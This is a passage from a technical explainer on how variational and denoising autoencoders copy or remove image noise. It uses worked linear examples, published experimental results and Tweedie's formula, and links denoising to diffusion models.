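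That would be a small loss if real images varied in only ten directions, but photographs vary at least a little in almost every direction. Suppose the clean images of the worked example also contain faint texture, with variance 0.01 in 45 of the remaining directions and 0.001 in the other 45. A linear VAE with 55 code entries learns v = 0.001. Its gain for the stronger texture is (0.01 − 0.001)/0.01 = 0.9, which is right for clean images. With noise of variance 0.12, the best gain for that texture is 0.01/0.13 = 0.08. The VAE still uses 0.9, so it lets about half the noise through and has an error of 5.6, compared with 1.5 for the best linear filter.

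A low v makes the loss penalize small errors heavily, so the VAE has to encode faint detail, and noise of similar strength passes through the same code entries. A VAE that reproduces clean photographs almost perfectly is therefore likely to copy noise too.

Crescimanna and Graham (2019) partly tested this with deep networks in *The Variational InfoMax AutoEncoder*. They measured how accurately a classifier could identify handwritten digits from a VAE's codes, with and without noise in the input. With a standard VAE, accuracy was 80% for clean digits, 77% with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2, and 70% with 0.4. They also trained a VAE with the KL term multiplied by 0.2, which has the same effect on the best solution as dividing a fixed v by five. With its codes, accuracy was 93% for clean digits but fell to 66% with the weaker noise and 13% with the stronger, when guessing would give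 about 10%.

The same comparison on the CIFAR-10 photographs did not show this pattern. With the KL term multiplied by 0.4, accuracy was 31% on both clean images and images with noise of standard deviation 0.3, while the standard VAE's accuracy fell from 30% to 25%. All these accuracies are low, so this result is weak evidence either way. The experiments also measured only the codes, not the output images, so they show that noise changed the codes but not that the decoder reproduced the noise.

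### The encoder as a learned shortcut

A VAE's decoder and prior define which codes are plausible for a given image. Working these out exactly would require a separate calculation for each image, which is slow or impossible with a deep network. The encoder instead estimates them in a single pass, and training adjusts it to give good estimates on the training images. If those images are all clean, training doesn't determine how the encoder responds to corrupted ones, just as in a plain autoencoder.

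In the worked example, suppose we train a linear VAE with ten code entries on the clean images without texture, and its encoder weights for the 90 directions outside the patterns keep random starting values with variance 1/100. Noise in those directions then adds 90 × 0.01 × 0.12 = 0.108 to the variance of each code entry, which raises the error from 1.2 to about 2.3.

If we keep the decoder, set v to the true noise variance of 0.12 and calculate the best code for each noisy image directly, the error is 1.07, the same as for the VAE trained on noisy images, so the decoder is not the problem. This kind of calculation can also replace the encoder in deep VAEs, but it takes many steps per image.

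Braun and colleagues give evidence from deep networks that the encoder is the weak part. They compared a VAE with a model that had the same decoder architecture but whose encoder was a probabilistic circuit, which can leave missing pixels out of its calculation. With random pixels missing, the average squared error on handwritten digits was 35.4 for the VAE and 5.1 for the other model. They attribute the whole difference to the encoder, which goes slightly too far because each model trained its own decoder and their losses also differed. But a gap this large is hard to explain by the decoders' weights alone.

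### Missing pixels and missing regions

Masks cause a further problem because they do not resemble the noise that a VAE's loss assumes. The reconstruction term treats the error in each pixel as an independent random value of variance v. Suppose a mask sets a block of 25 pixels to 0 in a region of intensity 0.5. With Gaussian noise of variance v = 0.12, the chance that a given pixel comes out at least 0.5 too dark is about 7%, and the chance that all 25 do is about 1 in 10²⁸. Under this noise model, a dark object in the picture is a far more likely explanation than a defect. Even an exact calculation of the code would therefore tend to reproduce the block if the decoder can draw one.

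Telling the model which pixels are missing helps greatly. In the worked example, a clean image with a 5 by 5 block erased still has 75 correct pixels, and the only unknowns are the amounts of the ten patterns. Unless some mixture of the patterns lies entirely inside the block, these 75 pixels determine all ten amounts, and the decoder can restore the block with no error. If the model isn't told which pixels are missing, the encoder receives the 25 zeros as if they were measurements, and with a gain of 1 the result has the projection's error of about 0.8.

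Braun and colleagues tested this situation on eight sets of images. They trained a VAE on complete images, with codes of 64 numbers for the simplest sets and 256 for the rest, and then erased pixels from the test images by setting them to zero. They also tested MIWAE, a VAE variant designed for incomplete data, trained on images with half the pixels missing at random. The following errors are averages over all levels of random erasure from 0% to 95%.

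| Images | VAE | MIWAE |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 35.4 | 9.2 |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 55.8 | 32.8 |
| CelebA (faces) | 1,096 | 576 |

The standard VAE's output became blurry and finally unrecognisable as more pixels disappeared. Its code was so small that it lost the picture more than it copied the scattered zeros. Braun and colleagues also tried filling the gaps with the mean instead of zeros, which improved the reconstruction of MNIST digits but made no statistically significant difference on CIFAR or on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

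MIWAE's advantage did not extend to missing regions. Braun and colleagues ranked the models on nine other kinds of corruption, mostly gaps that grew from one side, the border or the centre, as well as bands and salt-and-pepper noise. The standard VAE had a lower squared error than MIWAE on seven of the nine and scored better on structural similarity on all nine. Both models reconstructed missing regions poorly, so the standard VAE's better rank does not make it a good choice. Braun and colleagues suggest that MIWAE did worse because it had trained on only one pattern of missing pixels.

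A larger network did not solve the problem either. NVAE, the deep VAE that often kept the zeros in its output, reconstructs complete images almost perfectly, as one would expect from a network with a gain close to 1 in almost every direction. Braun and colleagues gave it images missing 70% or 90% of their pixels at random, the right half, or a square from the centre. They repeated the test after the extra training on half-erased images, which lasted a quarter as long as the original training.

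The extra training helped somewhat at 70% random erasure. At 90% the network still failed in the same ways, and it could not reconstruct missing halves or squares at all. The extra training also damaged performance on complete images, even more for CelebA than for CIFAR. The number of bits needed to encode a CelebA colour value rose from 2.27 to 104.26, while an uncompressed value takes 8. Braun and colleagues report that this retraining needs careful calibration and can make the network collapse completely. Their result is evidence against a short round of extra training with one kind of erasure, but it does not rule out training a VAE on corrupted inputs from the start.

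### Why blur and fine noise fare differently

A VAE can remove one kind of corruption and copy another. Yamaç and colleagues tested a version of the autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion whose decoder had been trained further with squared error. They measured how closely the output matched the input using peak signal-to-noise ratio, where an increase of 10 decibels (dB) means a tenth of the mean squared error.

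The VAE reached 27.59 dB on 200 clean video frames, and 29.11, 30.84, 32.85, 35.22 and 37.01 dB on the same frames with increasing motion blur. Its error on the clean frames was almost nine times its error on the most blurred ones. A detector that scored frames by this error would have ranked a random blurred frame as more unusual than a random clean one only 3.5% of the time.

Gaussian noise had the opposite effect. On 24 photographs, adding noise with a standard deviation of 25, on a scale from 0 to 255, reduced the match between output and input from 26.49 to 18.86 dB. With pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, 18.86 dB corresponds to a mean squared error of about 0.013, which is larger than the noise variance of 0.0096. A network that copied the noise would have had a much lower error. The result does not show that the output was close to the clean photograph, because Yamaç and colleagues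 compared it only with the noisy input.

The size of the code explains much of this. The Stable Diffusion autoencoder reduces each 8 by 8 patch of a colour image from 192 values to four. Fine noise takes nearly all 192 values to describe, so a linear network with a code this size could pass on only about 2% of it. Blur, by contrast, removes the fine detail that the code has least room for and leaves smooth content that fits easily.

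The worked example reproduces both effects. We use a linear network with a code of five numbers and assume that the five patterns it keeps are smooth and the five it drops are fine. On clean images, the error between its output and the input is 5, the variance of the fine patterns. If blur erases the fine patterns and leaves the smooth ones unchanged, this error falls to 0, although the error between the output and the sharp original is still 5. If we instead add noise to the clean images, the error between the output and the input rises to 16.4, because the code cannot represent 95% of the noise.

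The linear VAE behaves similarly even when its code is large. Smooth directions have a high variance in photographs, so their gain is close to 1. Fine directions have a low variance, and their gain is near 0 if v is about as large as that variance. Yamaç and colleagues attribute the blur result to this tendency, which they say comes from the prior's pull on the codes. Their comparison cannot separate this from the effect of code size, because their plain autoencoder's code was three quarters the size of the image and their VAE's code was 1/48 the size. The two networks also differed in architecture and training data.

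That plain autoencoder provides a check on the argument about code size. Its output matched the noisy input photographs at 26.49 dB, an error of about 0.0022. A linear network that keeps three quarters of all directions would drop a quarter of the noise and have an error of about 0.0024. The measured error is close to this, which suggests that the autoencoder passed on roughly three quarters of the noise.

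Rain, which appears as thin streaks, affected the VAE much as noise did. The match fell from 30.53 dB on clean pictures to 20.75 dB on pictures with heavy rain, though the two sets showed different scenes.

### Studies in which VAEs removed noise

Some older experiments found VAEs to be fairly robust, but they differ from the tests above mainly in code size and training inputs. In *Fisher Auto-Encoders*, Elkhalil, Hasan and colleagues (2020) trained VAEs with a code of only 8 numbers on 784-pixel handwritten digits, and with 64 numbers on CelebA faces. They then corrupted the test images and measured how far the reconstructions were from the clean originals. A linear network with an 8-number code could pass on only about 1% of the pixel noise, so these VAEs had little capacity for copying.

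Their errors came from the codes. As the noise grew, the codes of different digits became mixed up, so the decoder was more likely to draw the wrong digit. Elkhalil and colleagues' method adds a penalty on how strongly the encoder's distribution changes when the input changes slightly. It had a lower error than the VAE under Gaussian noise on both sets of images. This fits the view that the encoder is the weak part, although the two methods also used different priors and decoder distributions. When random pixels of the faces were set to zero, the two methods performed about equally, and both did better than a third autoencoder without such a penalty.

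Karkare, Paffenroth and Mahindre (2021), in *Blind Image Denoising and Inpainting Using Robust Hadamard Autoencoders*, compared a VAE with a plain autoencoder on CIFAR-10 photographs. Each image had some salt-and-pepper noise and a missing block of 10 by 10 pixels filled with grey. The errors below are root mean squared errors relative to the clean image.

| Noisy pixels per image | Plain autoencoder | VAE |
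|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.030 | 0.067 |
| 70 | 0.057 | 0.105 |
| 350 | 0.279 | 0.199 |

The VAE was better only under heavy noise. Under light noise, losing detail increased the error by more than removing noise reduced it. A linear VAE with a large v shows the same trade-off. In the worked example with v = 1, its error is 8.0, which is higher than the projection's, but doubling the noise strength would hardly change it.

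Karkare and colleagues gave their VAE corrupted images as input and trained it with clean images as the target, so it was also a denoising autoencoder. The comparison therefore does not show that the random code or the prior produced the advantage.

Even with this training, the VAE did poorly on images with large missing blocks. With 70 noisy pixels per image, its error was 0.062 for a missing block of 5 by 5 pixels, 0.105 for 10 by 10 and 0.376 for 20 by 20. The plain autoencoder had a lower error at all three sizes, but its error also rose about sixfold, from 0.039 to 0.239.

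## Training on corrupted inputs with clean targets

A denoising autoencoder can have the same layers as a plain one, but its training pairs differ. The network receives a corrupted image, and the loss compares its output with the clean original. Reproducing the noise then raises the loss instead of lowering it, so copying the input is no longer the best solution, even if the code is large enough to hold all of it.

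### The training loop

Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, trained their networks by repeating five steps:

1. Draw a clean image x from the training set.
2. Corrupt it at random to get y, for example by adding noise or setting some pixels to zero.
3. Encode y and decode the result to get the output h(y).
4. Compute the loss between h(y) and the clean x.
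5. Change the weights of the encoder and decoder slightly to lower this loss.

Step 2 belongs to training only. In use, the network receives images that are already damaged.

Each image should get fresh corruption every time it is used in training, as Vincent and colleagues specified in 2010. Suppose we corrupt 100 training images from the worked example once and reuse the copies. A single linear layer has 100 weights for each output pixel, enough to match all 100 clean targets exactly. Its training loss is zero, but it has fitted those particular noise values and will do badly on new images. With fresh noise, the same target comes with a different input each time, and no fixed set of weights can match it perfectly.

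The loss in step 4 can be the squared error. For pixels between 0 and 1, Vincent and colleagues used the cross-entropy, in which each output stands for the probability that a pixel is white. Both losses are lowest when the output is the conditional mean, which is the average of all clean images that could have produced y, weighted by their probability given y.

### Why copying no longer pays

In the worked example, the copier's loss rises from 0 with a noisy target to 12 with a clean one. To find the best linear network, take one direction in which the picture has variance λ and the noise has variance 0.12. If the network multiplies this direction by a gain g, the average error is

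(1 − g)² λ + 0.12 g².

The left term is the part of the picture the network loses, and the right term is the noise it lets through. In the 90 directions that contain only noise, λ is 0, so the error is lowest at g = 0. Along each of the ten patterns, λ is 1 and the best gain is 1/1.12 = 0.893, which leaves an error of 0.12/1.12 = 0.107 per pattern. The total error is 1.07, compared with 1.2 for the projection and 12 for the copier.

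A linear VAE trained on noisy images also reached 1.07, but only with the right decoder variance. The denoising objective has no decoder variance to set, and it gives the same result for every code of ten or more numbers.

| Code size | Error to clean image, noisy target | Error to clean image, clean target |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.07 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 1.07 |
| 50 | 6 | 1.07 |
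| 100 | 12 | 1.07 |

Clean targets reduce the error by only 0.13 at the ideal code size, but by almost 11 at a code size of 100. Similarly, the small autoencoders in *From Core to Detail*, which had narrow codes, gave nearly the same error with either target. Clean targets help most in networks with a large code or none, and photographs usually need a large code.

Corruption also breaks the tie that arises when a plain autoencoder trains on clean images. For a single linear layer with weight matrix W, the noise has mean zero and is independent of the picture, so the loss splits into two parts:

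average ‖W(x + n) − x‖² = average ‖Wx − x‖² + 0.12 × (sum of squared weights).

The first part is the loss on clean images, which is zero for both the identity and the projection. The second part is 12 for the identity and 1.2 for the projection. The two no longer tie because the noise, unlike the clean images, varies in all 100 directions. For a linear layer, adding noise to the input is therefore exactly the same as weight decay with a strength equal to the noise variance.

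Nonlinear networks have no such simple formula, but copying the input still gives a loss equal to the noise, and any network that removes some of the noise without harming the picture has a lower loss. The network therefore doesn't need a bottleneck. In their 2008 experiments, Vincent and colleagues chose network sizes by their results on validation images, and for most tasks the best first layer was overcomplete, typically with 2,000 units for 784 pixels.

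The copying test can be used to check a trained denoiser. For the best possible network, the error to the clean image equals the pass-through times the squared length of the noise. In the example, the pass-through is 0.089 and the squared length is 12, so the error should be 1.07. If the measured error is larger, the network removes too much, and mixing a little of the input back into the output would lower the error. A smaller error means the network removes too little. A match does not prove that training succeeded, because the projection and the copier also satisfy the equation.

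### Why denoised images look blurred

A single pixel with uniform noise illustrates how the conditional mean behaves. Suppose the clean value is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the noise lies between −0.6 and 0.6. The noisy value then ranges from −0.6 to 0.6 if the clean value is 0, and from 0.4 to 1.6 if it is 1.

| Noisy reading | Possible clean values | Best output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
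| 0.5 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 |

The best denoiser makes no error outside the overlap between 0.4 and 0.6. One reading in six falls inside the overlap, where the squared error is 0.25, so the average error is 0.042. The copier's error is 0.12. The best linear denoiser, which can only scale readings towards the mean of 0.5, has an error of 0.081. The best denoiser has about half that error because it is nonlinear, so it can map every reading outside the overlap to one of the only two clean values.

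The output of 0.5 is a grey that never occurs in a clean pixel. Similarly, if the noise leaves two positions of an edge in a picture equally plausible, the pixels between them are black in one version and white in the other, and the output with the lowest squared error is grey. Rounding every 0.5 to 0 or 1 would make the picture sharper, but it would double the squared error on those pixels because the rounded value would be wrong half the time.

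Neighbouring pixels remove much of the uncertainty. If two pixels always share the same clean value, that value is uncertain only when both readings fall in the overlap, which happens one time in 36. With four such pixels, all the readings fall in the overlap one time in 1,296. A trained network can combine evidence across a smooth region such as a wall or a clear sky, so it cleans these areas well. It blurs edges and fine texture, where neighbouring pixels often have different clean values.

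### Moving images back to where the data lie

The 2008 paper also describes denoising geometrically. An image of 100 pixels is a point in a space with 100 axes, and real images occupy only a thin region of it, often called a manifold. Corruption usually pushes a point out of this region. The denoiser learns to move it back, and it must take larger steps for points that are farther away.

In the worked example, the region is a flat sheet with ten dimensions. Noise moves an image a distance of about 3.5, with 3.3 perpendicular to the sheet and 1.1 along it. The denoiser removes the perpendicular part completely. Like the projection, it cannot separate the part along the sheet from the picture, so it can only shrink the result by 11% towards the average image. The output is therefore on the sheet, but not at the same point as the clean image.

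Real images lie on something more like a curved surface. *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* (Alain and Bengio, 2012) describes how a denoising autoencoder adapts to this. Its output has to change when the input moves along the surface, or the network could not tell neighbouring images apart. When the input moves off the surface, the output should ideally stay constant. A nonlinear network can use different directions for a face and a landscape, whereas principal component analysis must use the same ones everywhere.

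Alain and Bengio also show that when the noise is Gaussian with a small variance σ², the loss is approximately the ordinary reconstruction error on clean images plus a penalty. The penalty is σ² times the sum of the squared sensitivities of every output pixel to every input pixel. For a linear layer, the sensitivities are the weights, so the loss becomes the weight-decay equation above.

A curved surface also explains blur. When several clean images are plausible, the denoiser can output their average. The average of several points on a curve usually lies slightly off the curve, just as 0.5 lies between the two possible values of the pixel, so the output can be an image that could not occur.

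### The link to the density of the data

For Gaussian noise, an exact formula gives how far and in which direction the best denoiser moves an image. Its derivation takes four steps. Let p(y) be the probability density of noisy images, which is high where noisy images are common, and let G be the bell curve of the noise, with variance σ² in every pixel.

1. The density p(y) is the average of G(y − x) over all clean images x.
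2. When y changes, G(y − x) has the slope G(y − x) × (x − y)/σ². This is a property of the bell curve.
3. The slope of p(y) is therefore the average of G(y − x) × (x − y)/σ² over all clean images.
4. Divide by p(y). The factors G(y − x)/p(y) are exactly the weights that turn an average over all clean images into the conditional mean m(y), so the right side becomes (m(y) − y)/σ². The left side, a slope divided by its own density, is the gradient of the logarithm of p.

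The result is

m(y) − y = σ² × gradient of log p(y).

*Generalized Compressed Sensing for Image Reconstruction with Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2024) gives a short proof of this kind. The formula is much older than denoising autoencoders. According to *A noise-corrected Langevin algorithm and sampling by half-denoising* (2024), Robbins published it in 1956 and credited it to Maurice Tweedie, and Miyasawa published it independently in 1961. Many authors now call it Tweedie's formula.

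This formula gives the same gains as the worked example if the noise and the amounts of the patterns are both Gaussian. Along a pattern, the noisy images have variance 1.12, so the gradient of the log density at an amount y is −y/1.12. Multiplying by the noise variance, 0.12, gives a step of −0.107y, which leaves 0.893y. In a direction with only noise, the gradient is −y/0.12, so the step is −y and leaves zero.

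The best denoiser thus moves every image towards more common noisy images, with larger steps where the log density is steeper. The formula holds for any noise strength, but p is the density of the noisy images, which is the clean density blurred by the noise. Alain and Bengio prove that as the noise shrinks, the step divided by σ² approaches the gradient of the log density of the clean images.

They also point out that a small reconstruction error doesn't always mean an input is typical. The error is small wherever the density is flat, which can be at the bottom of a valley as well as at a peak. In the one-pixel example with Gaussian noise of variance 0.12, the best outputs for readings of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 are 0.16, 0.5 and 0.84. The reading of 0.5 lies in the valley between the two common values but comes back unchanged, so an anomaly detector based on this denoiser's reconstruction error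 would rate it as perfectly normal.

The formula does not hold for uniform noise. *Energy-Tweedie* (2025) derives a version for general noise, in which the gradient of log p(y) is the average slope of the log noise density over all clean images that could have produced y. A uniform density is flat inside its range, so this average is zero almost everywhere. In the one-pixel example, the density of readings is level between −0.6 and 0.4, yet the best denoiser moves a reading of 0.3 to 0. A network trained with uniform noise still approximates the conditional mean, but the density's gradient cannot be computed from its output.

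Diffusion models, which produce most of today's AI-generated images, grew out of this link. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) traces them to later work by Vincent, who showed that training a denoiser recovers the gradient of the log density. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* describes their training as a series of denoising tasks at different noise strengths. To generate an image, a program starts from pure noise and moves step by step in the direction the denoiser indicates, while lowering the assumed noise strength. Some networks predict the noise instead of the clean image. *Universal Local Error and Realized Amplification for the First-Order EDM Predictor* (2026) shows that the choice makes no difference in principle, because the noisy image is the denoised image plus the predicted noise and, given the noisy image, either one determines the other.

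An earlier method of generating images by denoising also works with other kinds of corruption. In *Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models*, Bengio, Yao and colleagues (2013) train a network to output a probability distribution over clean images instead of a single average. To generate images, they repeatedly corrupt an image and draw a clean one from the distribution the network outputs. They prove that the images drawn eventually follow the distribution of the data if the network has learned the right probabilities and the corruption is broad enough for the process to reach every possible image. Some corruption is needed because the process would otherwise never leave its starting image. If the corruption were total, the network would have to learn the whole distribution of images at once, and denoising would make that no easier. With partial corruption, each corrupted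 image has only a few plausible originals, and their distribution is much simpler to learn.

### From associative memory to feature learning

The people who developed denoising autoencoders mostly had goals other than cleaning images. Vincent and colleagues trace the idea to LeCun's doctoral thesis and a paper by Gallinari and co-workers, both from 1987. That work aimed to build an associative memory, a network that recalls a stored pattern from a damaged version of it. The networks learned to restore binary patterns in which a random fraction of the bits were flipped, and LeCun counted how many patterns a network could recall correctly. The procedure could also pass the output back through the network several more times.

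The 2008 paper aimed instead to find better starting weights for deep networks. These networks were hard to train from random weights, and researchers had found that it helped to train each layer first without labels. Stacked plain autoencoders worked for this, though usually not quite as well as a rival method, the deep belief network. Vincent and colleagues suspected that a good code should stay almost the same when part of the input is missing, and they used denoising to encourage this.

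They trained one denoising autoencoder on the images, kept its encoder and discarded its decoder. They then passed clean images through this encoder and trained a second denoising autoencoder to recover the resulting codes from corrupted versions of them. After training three layers this way, they added a classifier and trained the whole stack on labelled, uncorrupted images.

They tested this on eight classification tasks with small images, most of them variants of handwritten digit recognition with 10,000 training images. The corruption set randomly chosen pixels to zero, and they used validation images to choose the share of pixels for each task. The table shows the percentage of test images that the networks misclassified.

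| Task | Plain autoencoders | Denoising autoencoders | Pixels erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 3.46 | 2.80 | 10% |
| Rotated digits | 10.30 | 10.29 | 10% |
| Digits on random pixel noise | 11.28 | 10.38 | 40% |
| Digits on image backgrounds | 23.00 | 16.68 | 25% |
| Rotated digits on image backgrounds | 51.93 | 44.49 | 25% |
| Tall or wide rectangles | 2.41 | 1.99 | 10% |
| Rectangles made of image patches | 24.05 | 21.59 | 25% |
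| Convex or concave shapes | 18.41 | 19.06 | 10% |

Corruption helped most on digits with photographs behind them. It made no difference on rotated digits, and on convex shapes the denoising version was slightly worse, though the 95% confidence intervals overlap. On images with random pixel noise, perhaps the case most relevant to copying, the gain was under one percentage point. A three-layer deep belief network misclassified only 6.73% of these images.

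When Vincent and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2010, the error fell to 9.53% on rotated digits and to 43.76% on rotated digits with image backgrounds. They also tested a task outside vision, recognising musical genres from short audio clips, where denoising brought no measurable gain. The error was 16.02% with denoising and 16.15% without, and the standard deviation across repeated splits of the data was more than one percentage point.

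These experiments are good evidence that denoising produces more useful features than plain reconstruction. They provide little evidence about copying, because the networks classified undamaged images and nobody measured their reconstructions. Charte, Charte and colleagues (2020), in *An analysis on the use of autoencoders for representation learning*, note that other ways of training deep networks have overtaken the original use of autoencoders for that purpose, and that people now use them mainly for other applications, such as repairing noisy signals.

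In 2008, the same year as the first paper by Vincent and colleagues, Jain and Seung built a deep convolutional network for restoring images, which was a separate line of work. Each layer learned to reconstruct the clean image a little better than the layer before. Vincent and colleagues report that the network matched or beat the best specialised denoising methods of the time, and that neither group initially knew of the other's work.

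### Filters learned with noise and with weight decay

In 2010, Vincent and colleagues tested whether adding noise is only an indirect way of applying weight decay, as the equation for a linear layer might suggest. They trained nonlinear autoencoders on 12-by-12-pixel patches of nature photographs and looked at the filters. A filter is the set of weights that connect the input pixels to one entry of the code, and displaying it as an image shows what that entry responds to.

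A plain autoencoder with 200 code entries for the 144 pixels learned filters that looked random, as expected if it mainly copied its input. With 50 entries, the filters became small blobs. Vincent and colleagues then added weight decay to the 200-entry autoencoder, at ten strengths from 0.0001 to 1. At best, this brought back some of the blobs. When they replaced the weight decay with Gaussian noise on the input, with standard deviation 0.5, the filters became edge detectors, each sensitive to an edge at a particular place and angle. Very weak noise gave the same random-looking filters as no noise.

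Edge detectors are useful for denoising because an edge extends over many pixels, so a filter that sums along it is much less sensitive to the noise in any single pixel. The equivalence with weight decay breaks down in a nonlinear network because noise penalises the sensitivity of the output rather than the weights themselves, and even this holds only for small noise. Vincent and colleagues judged the filters by eye and did not measure reconstruction error on these patches, so the experiment shows that the solution differs but not how much more noise it removes.

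### The denoising variational autoencoder

The same change to the training pairs works for a VAE. Im, Ahn and colleagues (2015), in *Denoising Criterion for Variational Auto-Encoding Framework*, corrupt the image x to get y, encode y into a distribution over codes, sample a code z from that distribution and decode z. The reconstruction term compares the output with the clean x, and the KL term compares the distribution computed from y with the prior.

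Corrupting a VAE's input while keeping the clean image as the target changes what the loss means. An ordinary VAE's loss is an upper limit on the negative log-probability that the model gives to an image. The gap between the two is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true distribution of codes for that image. If the encoder receives a randomly corrupted image, its distribution for the clean image is an average over all possible corruptions. A black-and-white image of 784 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ corrupted versions, too many to average over, so Im and colleagues use only the distribution for the one they have drawn. They prove that the gap then becomes the average KL divergence between the codes for a corrupted image and the true codes for its clean original. Training therefore pushes the encoder to give a corrupted image the same codes as its clean original, an ability that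 a VAE trained only on clean images lacks.

The computable bound is valid but looser than the one based on the full average, although Im and colleagues state that it is tighter. KL divergence is convex, so the divergence of an averaged distribution is never larger than the average of the divergences. For a given decoder, the computable bound also cannot be tighter than the bound of an ordinary VAE whose encoder gives the best possible Gaussian for every clean image. Any improvement must therefore come from encoders that fall short of this, for instance on images outside the training set.

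Their experiments fit this explanation. On black-and-white MNIST digits, the loss per image was 96.14 without noise. Training with 5% salt-and-pepper noise lowered it to 95.52, but it was 96.12 with 10% noise and 96.83 with 15%. Noise helped a recurrent encoder more, lowering its loss from 96.07 to 94.30. This encoder processes its input in several passes and overfitted badly without noise. But when Im and colleagues drew fresh black-and-white versions of the grey digits at every training step, a VAE reached a loss of 93.88 without denoising, so more varied training images may account for much of the benefit.

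These figures measure how well a model describes digits, not how much noise its output contains. Copying is easier to assess in the linear case. In the worked example, a linear denoising VAE multiplies each of the ten patterns by 0.893 − v, where v is the decoder variance, and removes all other directions. With a code of 100 numbers and the mean code as the decoder's input, its errors compare as follows with those of the VAE whose target is the noisy image.

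| Decoder variance v | Error to clean image, noisy target | Error to clean image, clean target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.3 | 1.07 |
| 0.06 | 3.8 | 1.11 |
| 0.12 | 1.07 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 10 |

With a clean target, a small decoder variance v does no harm, because the target has no noise to reproduce. A large v still erases the picture, and at v = 1 the output is the average image. If the VAE learns v, the learned value is about 0.012 and the error is 1.07. Clean targets thus make v much easier to choose, at least in the linear case.

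### Noise that remains in the code

A denoising autoencoder can produce a clean output from a code that still contains traces of the corruption. To look for such traces, Li, Swersky and Zemel (2014), in *Learning unbiased features*, trained several autoencoders with 100 code entries on 10,000 handwritten digits, using corruption that sets random pixels to zero. They then trained a classifier to tell from the code alone whether an input had been clean or corrupted. An accuracy of 50% would mean that the code contains no usable trace of the corruption.

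| Training method | Accuracy in telling clean from corrupted inputs |
|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 78.6% |
| Denoising autoencoder | 82.5% |
| Contractive autoencoder (penalty on the code's sensitivity to the input) | 77.9% |
| Penalty on differences between clean and corrupted codes | 61.1% |
| The same penalty plus denoising | 72.9% |

A classifier detected corruption more accurately from the denoising autoencoder's codes than from any other model's, contrary to the hope behind the 2008 paper that a damaged input would give almost the same code as a clean one. The accuracy was only four percentage points higher than for the plain autoencoder, on one small dataset, and it measures how easily a classifier can detect the corruption, not how much of it the code contains. Even so, the result is strong evidence against assuming that denoising makes codes insensitive to noise.

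This can happen because the loss compares the output, not the code, with the clean image. In the worked example, an encoder could pass all 100 noisy pixel values into the code unchanged, and the decoder could multiply the ten patterns by 0.893 and discard the rest. This network has an error of 1.07, the lowest possible for a linear network, although its code contains all the noise. A nonlinear decoder may even benefit if the code indicates how damaged the input is, because a badly damaged image should be corrected more strongly than a nearly clean one.

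The effect of input noise on the code doesn't matter to someone who needs only the restored image. But anyone who passes the code to a classifier or a search index should measure how much input noise changes it, and add a penalty on the code if it changes too much. The KL term of a denoising VAE is one such penalty. In the linear example, it removes all information from the 90 code entries that could otherwise carry noise.

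## Choosing the noise and its strength

Training a denoising autoencoder involves choosing the kind of noise, its strength, whether the strength varies, how much of the image to corrupt, and whether to add the noise to the pixels or to a compressed version of the image. For image restoration, a good starting point is pixel noise that resembles the noise expected in use, at a range of strengths. Other choices often work better for feature learning or defect detection.

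### Kind of noise

For a linear network, only the mean of the noise and the variances and correlations of its pixels matter, so Gaussian and uniform noise of equal variance lead to the same network. A nonlinear network also adapts to the shape of the distribution. Independent Gaussian noise is still the default because it is easy to generate and because the link between denoising and the density of the data is exact for Gaussian noise.

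Correlation between neighbouring pixels can do far more damage than a slightly wrong shape. Camera software often mixes neighbouring pixels, which turns fine grain into blotches. In an extreme version of the worked example, the noise still has a squared length of 12 but lies entirely along the ten patterns, with variance 1.2 in each. A linear network trained on independent noise multiplies each pattern by 0.893, so its pass-through on the blotchy noise is 0.89 and its error to the clean image is 9.7, compared with 1.07 on independent noise. A linear network trained on the blotchy noise would have an error of 5.5.

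*Transforming Noise Distributions with Histogram Matching* (2025) reports the same weakness in practice: supervised denoisers trained on Gaussian noise fail on real-world noise, and self-supervised ones trained on real-world noise struggle with synthetic noise. It transforms the unfamiliar noise towards the kind the denoiser can handle, without changing the denoiser. *IDF* (2025) describes methods that change the training instead, such as mixing noise levels, hiding random patches of the input, or giving the denoiser features from a network trained on images and text.

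The coarseness of the noise also matters when an autoencoder has to detect anomalies. *The role of noise in denoising models for anomaly detection* (2023) drew the training noise at different resolutions, enlarged it to the size of the image, and tested the networks on head CT scans with artificial bright spheres 5 to 50 mm across. Fairly coarse noise worked best for every sphere size, including the smallest. Because all the anomalies were synthetic spheres, the result is weak evidence about thin or faint lesions.

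### Strength

Weak training noise leaves much of the copying, and strong training noise makes the network erase detail. Both effects appear in the version of the worked example with faint texture, where the clean images also have variance 0.01 in 45 directions and 0.001 in the other 45. The table gives the best linear network's error relative to the clean image at each strength of training noise.

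| Variance of training noise | Error on clean images | Error at noise variance 0.12 | Error at noise variance 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.015 | 7.0 | 28.1 |
| 0.12 | 0.54 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.48 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

The network in the top row keeps 91% of the stronger texture and half of the weaker, along with the same shares of any noise in those directions. The network in the middle row does much better on noisy images but removes most of the texture from clean ones. No single linear network avoids this trade-off, because none can separate faint texture from noise of similar strength.

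Weak noise can also fail because the model learns slowly from it. Suppose the clean images have no texture and a linear layer starts as the identity. In a direction that contains only noise, each step of gradient descent shrinks the gain by a fraction proportional to the noise variance. With a step size of 0.01 and noise of variance 0.12, the gain falls to 0.1 after about 960 steps. With noise of variance 0.0012, the gain is still 0.98 after the same number of steps, and the error on images with noise of variance 0.12 is 11.5, close to the 12 that results from copying the input. This failure is hard to detect from the training loss, because copying such weak noise adds only 0.12 per image.

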